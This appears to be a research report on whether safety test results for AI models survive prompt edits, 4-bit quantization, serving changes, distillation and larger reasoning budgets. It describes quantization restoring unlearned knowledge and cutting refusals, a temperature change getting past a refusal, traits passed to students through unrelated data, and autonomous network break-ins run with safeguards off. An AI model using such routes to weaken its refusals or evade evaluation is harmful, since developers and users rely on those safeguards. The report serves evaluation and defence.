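Outsiders can only judge an edit they know about. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared what the main developers disclosed. Anthropic had published the prompts for its chat site and mobile apps since August 2024, and had promised to log changes. It listed three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The log did not apply to the developer interface, and the published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Since then, OpenAI has posted the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex as part of that tool's public code, where Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* found the ban on goblins, along with raccoons and pigeons. (The European Union's code of practice asks for the system prompt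 in a developer's report on its model.)

xAI's public record helped journalists in July 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, could report the new instruction about biased media while the bot was still running. But at least one of the lines that xAI later blamed for the antisemitic replies did not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, which would make it much harder for the two to differ. The software would have to record the complete text that reaches the model, because the July lines entered the prompt after the stage at which people normally edit it.

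Without such a record, users can only guess why a model behaves as it does. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which reproduces several edits that xAI made to Grok's prompt within one week, warns that people may mistake the effects of a prompt for fixed traits of the model. An outside tester can make the same mistake, and so can a regulator who compares this month's answers with last month's.

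Publication usually comes too late to stop a bad edit, so the checks beforehand matter more. Anthropic's new rules for Claude Code are among the most specific any developer has announced. The company now runs a broad set of tests on every system prompt edit, separately for each model, and continues to remove lines one at a time to see what each does. It has built tools that make edits easier to review. It also adds a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. Anthropic adopted these rules after a loss of programming quality and announced them only for Claude Code. A developer could apply the same procedure to refusals and deception, where a mistake could do more harm.

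The tests need not take long. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse questions about biological research, tested whether its neutral system prompt was distorting the results. It tried four alternatives on five models, using 36 of its questions. One alternative removed the system prompt. The others gave the model a professional role, vouched for the user, or told the model to refuse when in doubt. With five attempts at each question, each alternative required 180 answers per model, which a company could collect in an afternoon.

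To check the new prompt from week 4, Larch's developer should run the old and new prompts on the same weights, because a comparison with the week 1 results would mix the effect of the edit with that of two rounds of training. A third run with no system prompt would show how the model behaves without one, and would be a better guide for customers who plan to write their own. It would not reveal the worst case, since Grok behaved worse with some of xAI's editorial instructions than with none. To look for the worst case, the developer could add hostile or careless instructions to the prompt, including some that look innocent, such as asking the model to match the user's tone.

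## Does compressing a model or changing how it is served matter?

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits usually changes its behaviour very little. Storing them in 4 bits usually preserves its general ability but can make the model refuse noticeably more or less often, and it is hard to predict which. Changes to the serving software can have similar effects without altering the weights.

Companies compress models to save memory. A model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 100 at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits. Larch's developer tested the model at 16 bits in week 1 and compressed it to 8 bits in week 5.

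### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of values. Suppose the weights in one part of a model run from −0.75 to 0.75. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the permitted values are −0.75, −0.65 and so on up to 0.75, spaced 0.1 apart. Weights of 0.02 and 0.04 both become 0.05, so if fine-tuning had moved a weight from 0.02 to 0.04, rounding would erase the change. Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.006 apart. The two weights would then become roughly 0.021 and 0.038, and most of the change would survive.

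Rounding makes a few changes larger. A weight that moves from 0.09 to 0.11 crosses the midpoint between the permitted values 0.05 and 0.15, so its rounded value jumps from one to the other. With this spacing, rounding erases a change of 0.02 in about four weights out of five and makes it five times as large in the rest.

In practice, many quantization formats give each small group of weights its own range. Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, also use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output less than simple rounding would.

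### Forgotten knowledge that came back

Rounding a model's weights, known as quantization, can undo training that a developer meant to keep. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

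Before unlearning, one model could continue passages from the novels almost word for word, scoring 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. Unlearning cut its score to 13.0. Compressing the unlearned model to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but compressing it to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. A 4-bit copy of the original model scored 85.3.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning methods typically used a learning rate no more than a thirtieth of the one used to train Llama 3 8B, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Most of the altered weights therefore round to the same values as the originals. This fits the difference between 8 and 4 bits, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because rounding also enlarges a few of the changes, which should partly make up for the many it erases.

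They proposed raising the learning rate but altering only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one case this reduced the overlap score after 4-bit compression from 66.0 to zero, but the model's score for answering questions about the books fell only from 31.9 to 24.4. With another unlearning method, the remedy cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1% to 0.2%. Later methods don't seem to have solved the problem either, judging by the models that Shone and Dunlap examined in 2026.

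Rounding may also weaken an edit that made a model more dangerous. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals. The edited model gave harmful answers to 90.4% of forbidden requests at 16 bits and 87.5% at 4 bits. The difference was only nine requests out of 313, but the model's activations also separated dangerous requests from harmless ones somewhat better at 4 bits.

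Larch's refusal training in week 3 may have been a small change of this kind. Compressing the model to 8 bits should preserve most of that change, but compressing it to 4 bits might lose some of it.

### The same score with different answers

A compressed model can keep nearly the same score while changing many of its answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, a *flip*. They compressed models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, in six ways. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one of the six ways, storing the weights in 8 bits and leaving the activations at 16, caused almost no flips.

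Gains and losses roughly cancel because a model's wrong answers usually have a smaller lead in probability over the next choice. On a broad exam-style benchmark, the gap between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a slight disturbance was more likely to change a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Rounding changes 5% of the right answers, which loses 30. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those become right, which gains 30. The score stays at 60%, although 60 answers have switched between right and wrong.

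Larch could likewise score 31 out of 100 in biology before and after compression but solve a somewhat different set of problems each time. This would matter if the developer had argued that Larch was safe because it failed at one essential step. Flips were also more common on harder benchmarks, and tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to be hard.

Compression can also change more decisions when questions are unfamiliar. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small model that chooses among named options. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the model did little better than chance. One ready-made 8-bit conversion changed 30% of its decisions. Leaving a single type of layer at full precision reduced that to 2.9%, so a model labeled "8-bit" may not behave like the original.

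A developer can estimate the number of changed choices without an answer key. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of positions at which the model's most likely token changed closely matched the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. A total variation of 0.04 would mean that the most likely token had changed at about 4% of positions.

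### Refusals at 8 and 4 bits

Refusals need their own tests, because a compressed model can write as well as before but refuse far less. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found this in ten of 45 compressed copies. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a standard score for text quality rose by 8 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 68. (An AI judge counted somewhat smaller changes across the study.)

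Other studies found smaller effects or none. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested very small models and checked their measurements against human labels. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested slightly larger models and tried to explain why results differ.

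| Study | Models | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, up to about 7 billion weights | Refusals changed by at most 2.6 points | At most 2.7 points in one format (Q4_K_M), up to 57 in two others (AWQ and GPTQ) |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | 6, from 1.7 to 9 billion | Harmful answers changed by at most 2.9 points | At most 2.9 points, never upwards |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8, under 2 billion | One model refused 10 points more; no other significant change | Harmful answers rose by 2.6 points on average |
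| Kaya | 3, from 3 to 4 billion | No significant change | One model complied 6 points more, one complied 10 points less, and one showed no significant change |

These models are all much smaller than frontier models. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually had fewer flips, so the effects on a large commercial model may well be smaller. Kaya reports that in an earlier comparison of 66 compressed variants, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found no method that was consistently the safest.

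Kaya's experiments suggest why the results vary so much. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average effect on refusals nearly vanished. Reversing the sign of every real error seemed to reverse the effect, and larger errors in the same direction produced larger effects. The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their size, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

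Llama-3.2-3B complied less, but its 4-bit copy also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks 5.7 percentage points more often, so it had not become better at recognising danger. Qwen2.5-3B complied more only when Kaya prefilled the start of a compliant answer.

A developer who checks only general quality could miss such changes. When Kaya applied the rounding errors to Llama-3.2-3B at half strength, the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Checking the model's activations may not reveal such changes either. Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost unchanged even in copies that had lost a large share of their refusals. Messenger's finding that compressing Llama 3.1 8B changed the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests by at most 4.4% therefore may not mean that the model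 still refuses as often.

The way refusals are counted can also distort the result. Many studies count them by searching answers for stock phrases. Abbas and colleagues' first detector missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Using a corrected version, they measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits, but when they calibrated against human labels, they found that harmful answers had risen by only 2.6 points. A very small model can fail to refuse without giving any useful help.

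Attackers can also exploit quantization deliberately, which is another reason to test the compressed copy itself.

### When the server changes and the weights do not

Serving software also makes approximations. It caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token, and companies often compress this cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the cache and left the weights at 16 bits. With one 8-bit setting in vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 30.3% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. The rate was 7.1% with another 8-bit setting that keeps more digits of each number, and 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced values. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 kept nearly all their refusals even with a 3-bit cache.

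Sampling settings also matter, including *temperature*, which controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied temperature and compression together. According to Abbas and colleagues, it found that standard 4-bit compression had little effect on safety in most models and that temperature had larger effects. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a case in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a model's refusal.

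Other users' requests can also alter a model's answer. Servers process requests in batches, and under one common 8-bit compression scheme, the result for one request depends slightly on the others in its batch. When Abbas and colleagues rearranged the batches for six small models, the number of answers that changed was between 57% and 119% of the number changed by the compression itself.

Serving software can also change a model's answers when it malfunctions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although its weights stayed the same. Starting on August 5, one fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests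 went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Some had many misdirected, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

In late August, a misconfiguration also put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and obvious errors in some code. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each token. Its engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the software discard the most likely token. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

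Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Anthropic's postmortem covers poor answers rather than dangerous ones, but tests run only before release would miss either kind of fault if it arose later.

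### One model, several hosts

The faults affected customers of the same Claude model differently depending on which company's platform they used. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misdirected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

An open model can vary more between hosts, because each host chooses its own compression, cache format and serving software. Kaya compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B that different programs had compressed to the same 5 bits per weight, including overhead. One continued harmful answers 4.1 points more often than the original, while the other showed no significant change. Khan and Tiwari found at least nine 8-bit copies of their model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but no published evaluation of how the copies' decisions had changed.

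The original developer's safety results apply to an outside host's version only if the host uses the same settings or repeats the tests. Customers can use statistical tests to check whether two hosts appear to serve the same model, but a match does not show whether that model is safe.

### What to test again

Capability results normally carry over when a model is compressed to 8 bits. Refusal results usually do too, but they are worth checking because a poor conversion or cache format can cause large changes. As far as compression is concerned, Larch's developer can keep the biology score and rerun the refusal tests and known attacks on the compressed model.

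When a model is compressed to 4 bits, its original overall capability score is still a reasonable guide, and compression is more likely to reduce ability than add to it. The main exception is a model that scored low because of unlearning. The developer needs to test that model's capabilities again after compression. Refusal and jailbreak tests need to be repeated for every 4-bit copy, including copies in different formats. Below 4 bits, the developer should repeat the capability tests as well.

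Propensity results are harder to judge because nearly all this research counts refusals. It offers little evidence about whether compression makes a model more likely to exceed its permissions or hide its mistakes. Larch's developer should therefore repeat the 1,000 office tasks even at 8 bits.

It would be simpler to compress the model before the main tests and run them with the serving software customers will use. Later changes to that software could still cause problems, so the developer would also need to keep running a smaller set of tests on the live service.

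## Do results for a large model cover its smaller distilled variants?

Results for a large model can set a rough upper limit on the capabilities of a smaller model distilled from it, provided someone has compared the two in each dangerous domain. They are a poor guide to whether the smaller model refuses harmful requests or how it behaves in ordinary use. Larch Mini, which the developer trained on Larch's outputs in week 5, therefore needs its own safety tests.

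### Learning from a teacher's answers

Distillation uses a *teacher*, usually a large model, to train a *student*, usually a smaller one. In the simplest method, the teacher answers many questions, and the developer discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. At each position in an answer, training raises the probability the student gives the teacher's next token. DeepSeek made six small models this way in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

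A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives 60% to "acid", 30% to "base" and 10% to "salt", the written answer contains only one of these words, but the probabilities show how likely the others were.

Quantizing a model rounds each of its weights, and pruning deletes some weights and keeps the rest. In both cases, an engineer can compare the new weights with the originals to see what changed. An engineer can't do this with Larch Mini, because it has fewer weights than Larch and its training started from a different model's weights.

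A student also keeps much of what it learned before distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists a different starting model for each of DeepSeek's six students, from a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A student can therefore contain knowledge its teacher lacks, and its refusals may come from another company's safety training.

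### The argument from a stronger sibling

If testers can't get anything dangerous out of a large model, they will presumably fail with a weaker one too. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe, and gives the other two similar protections, it should have little left to do for them. (Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, was explaining a provision in the European Union's code for "safer" models.)

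A large model's results cover a smaller distilled variant only if the variant is no more capable in any domain that matters, has safeguards at least as good, and is neither cheaper nor open to more people. The results must also still hold for the larger model, and Larch's biology score from week 1 may not.

### Is the smaller model weaker at everything?

DeepSeek's students learned a great deal from R1 but didn't overtake it on any of the reasoning tests DeepSeek reported for them.

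| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Doctoral-level science | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The ability transferred unevenly. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but only 26% as high in programming. It beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics, 28.9% to 9.3%, but trailed it on science, 33.8% to 49.9%, so a model's lead in mathematics doesn't show that it is also better at virology.

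In more recent models, a smaller variant occasionally outscores a larger one in the dangerous domains themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the largest, then Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Terra scored highest of the three on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, at 84.1%, above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. The test has only 60 questions, and OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, so Terra's lead could easily be chance.

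Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from October 2025, also did better than a larger model on one measure. In a test of evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA, it scored 0.50 on the hardest criterion, compared with 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card. It scored higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4 on one long virology task (0.76 against 0.60) and lower on another (0.17 against 0.58).

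A developer can't know that the smaller model is weaker in a domain without testing it there. But cheap automated tests may be enough to show that it is, and the developer can then rely on the larger model's results from the expensive studies.

The larger model also has to be recent, because old results for a bigger model may be a poor guide to what a new small one can do. On OpenAI's hacking challenges, Terra beat GPT-5.5, the company's previous flagship, and Luna beat GPT-5.4, the flagship before that.

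Developers can influence which model ranks higher on a capability through how they train each one. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that matches or beats the more expensive Claude Fable 5 on many evaluations but is weaker at hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on relevant material. By specialising a small model in biology, a company could instead make it stronger than a larger model in that field.

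Lower ability can also make accidents more likely. OpenAI tested whether its models could work on a coding task without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73.

### When the weaker model is cheaper

A small model's lower price can make up for its lower success rate. Suppose an attempt to break into a computer costs $10 with a large model and succeeds 10% of the time, while an attempt with a small model costs $1 and succeeds 3% of the time. For $100, an attacker gets ten attempts with the large model and a 65% chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts with the small model and a 95% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker loses only money when one fails, which is more realistic for hacking than for growing a pathogen.

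When DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model answered each AIME question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score for a single attempt. The student also needs only about 1% of the memory that R1 does at the same precision, so many more people can run it.

Companies sell small models partly for work in which many copies run in parallel, and Anthropic recommends Haiku 4.5 for this. Small models may also receive more suspicious requests. Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because this inconveniences honest users, OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Some of the retried prompts will be ones that the safeguards were right to block.

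### Do refusals transfer too?

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, February 2025) compared how often three models responded safely to harmful requests. The models were R1, Llama 3.3 and the 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had made from Llama 3.3.

| Safe responses to | Llama 3.3 (before distillation) | Distilled student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
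| Harmful requests of many kinds | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Requests to run harmful code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Instructions to trick someone in a phishing conversation | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Distillation made Llama less safe on all four tests. On two of them, the distilled model was also less safe than R1, so R1's results would have overstated the distilled model's safety. The distilled model's harmful answers also tended to be more useful than Llama's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have damaged Llama's existing safety training, which fits the earlier evidence that training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

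These models are nearly two years old, but later work also finds that safety behaviour transfers unreliably. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models, but were much better at protecting private information. In one test designed to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time and the ordinary models 96.5%.

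A student may also copy how a teacher's reasoning looks without relying on it in the same way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the opening sentence of reasoning strongly affected whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight Llama student refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. Distillation is one possible explanation for the difference, since the student learned by imitating reasoning rather than by finding out which reasoning worked.

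Rare behaviours may not transfer at all. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that almost always refused when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, though training on the teachers' probabilities could transfer substantially more. Larch's new refusals from week 3 apply to a few unusual attacks, so Larch Mini might not inherit them if its training data contains no such attacks.

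Developers can distil refusals deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered to refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones, and produced students that learned from its safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. A distilled model can therefore have safeguards equal to the larger model's, but the developer still has to check that it does.

Protections outside the weights need checking as well. DeepSeek runs a separate filter around R1 in its own service. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without this filter and 4.3% with it. People who download a distilled model don't get the filter, and DeepSeek's safety report on R1 includes no results for the distilled models.

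### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. The researchers instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

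In most of the early experiments, the teacher and student came from the same model or closely matched ones. A simplified calculation shows why this helps, for a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the student's starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's, where δ is small. On the number sequences, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by Δ = ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number, so

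δ · Δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

Whenever the outputs differ, the student therefore moves partly in the direction δ, which includes the trait, no matter what the data is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the result no longer follows. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to low-rank adapters.

A related effect can cross between model families when the data consists of ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B using 22 scenarios in which an objective conflicted with people's safety, one to accept the risk of harm and the other to avoid it. They then had both versions answer questions in science, mathematics and similar subjects, and trained student models from other families on the correct answers. This data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

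They then tested the students in new scenarios where a business goal conflicted with human welfare. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful choice 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

Filtering the data would not easily prevent this. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, and these were often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the effect either.

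Standard refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a developer who ran only those tests on Larch Mini could miss such a change. However, Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers differ, and the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model. Ordinary distillation may well produce smaller shifts.

### How companies have tested their small models

Companies have usually tested their small models directly, but less thoroughly than their large ones. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gave that model its own rating in each risk category and rated it Medium risk overall. Later that year, the *o3 and o4-mini system card* covered a large and a small model together and concluded that neither reached OpenAI's High threshold in any category.

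Anthropic couldn't rely on its assessments of stronger models for Haiku 4.5, because it planned to release Haiku with weaker protections than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had. It had to show that Haiku didn't need the stronger protections. It ran automated biology, autonomy and hacking tests on several snapshots, including helpful-only versions, and reported the results from the snapshot that scored highest on most tests. It did no trials with human volunteers and no expert red-teaming.

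Anthropic compared Haiku with Sonnet 4, an older model already on sale with the weaker protections. Haiku scored clearly lower on three of the five biology evaluations and solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges, compared with Sonnet 4's 22. Given the mixed virology results, this is decent evidence that the two models were broadly similar, but weaker evidence about what an expert could get Haiku to do.

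For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied more on the larger model.

| Evidence or safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests, practical biology tests and hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for severe exploits in widely used software | Yes | Inherited from Sol | Inherited from Sol |
| Published scores for designing proteins and DNA | Yes | No | No |
| Capability tests by outside organisations | Yes | No | No |
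| Simulated release, using past conversations | Yes | No | No |
| Classifiers that monitor the model's activations | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI used the search for severe exploits to rule out Critical, its highest level of hacking risk. It applied Sol's result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on simpler tests such as the hacking challenges. The argument is fairly good here because OpenAI checked the models' ranking on hacking tests.

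OpenAI also concluded that none of the three models was Critical in biology, although it published scores on the relevant tests only for Sol. Sol's scores are better evidence about the smaller models where they fall well below the threshold. Sol identified working proteins 7.6% of the time against a threshold of 30%, so a smaller model would have to be far better to cross it. On predicting which virus shells would assemble properly, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, and a smaller model that did only modestly better would cross it.

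A company can also apply the larger model's protections to the smaller model instead of relying on the larger model's reassuring test results. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Claude Opus 5. If the smaller model is less dangerous than assumed, the main downside is some needless refusals. Larch's developer could do the same for Larch Mini, but some protections need adjusting first. For example, OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, because the same harmful request produces different activations in different models.

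## Do longer reasoning time and new tools make the old results obsolete?

More reasoning time and better tools can make a capability result obsolete even if the weights stay the same. Findings that a model *cannot* do something are the most likely to become outdated. The effect is large in hacking and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work, and close to zero on some other tests. In week 6, Larch's developer quadrupled the reasoning budget and added a tool for running code, but the system card still reported the biology score from week 1, before either change.

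### How the same weights do better

When a model reasons, it writes down intermediate results, which it can reread and correct, and this adds to the text on which it bases its answer. A tool adds text that the model might not have been able to produce alone, such as a web page or the output of a program. A scaffold runs these steps in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again.

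A long loop eventually produces more text than the model can read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, so a single attempt at a software task could use up to 30 million tokens. That total includes everything the model reads and writes during the attempt, whereas a reasoning budget like Larch's limits only what the model writes before each answer.

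Users can also simply try again. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts, provided the attempts are independent. But if 2% is an average over 100 problems, and the model always solves two of them and never solves the rest, fifty attempts would leave the score at 2%.

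Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy with a stolen password but hard with advice on growing a virus. Picking one of 50 sets of instructions at random brings the chance of success back to 2%. If a checker accepted every correct set and 5% of the wrong ones, picking at random from the accepted sets would succeed about 28% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognizing correct answers matters on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Letting models submit answers repeatedly raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9.3 points when it didn't.

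### Hacking with more tokens

The best evidence on large token budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and most of the paper's other contributors work. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could finish the range.

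Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was still improving at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later snapshot of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, so success depends on more than the token budget.

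*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solved for the first time when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of the 4.6 doublings. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is expensive for a tester running hundreds of attempts but not for a criminal with one target.

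Another measure of the gain is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in AISI's analysis, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the lower limit to compare models over time, because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the lower limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

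AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The models' safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, at $50 a run an attacker could afford many attempts, and a test based on a few short attempts would be a poor measure of that attacker's chances.

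### Where extra computing adds little

Results outside hacking are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
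| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
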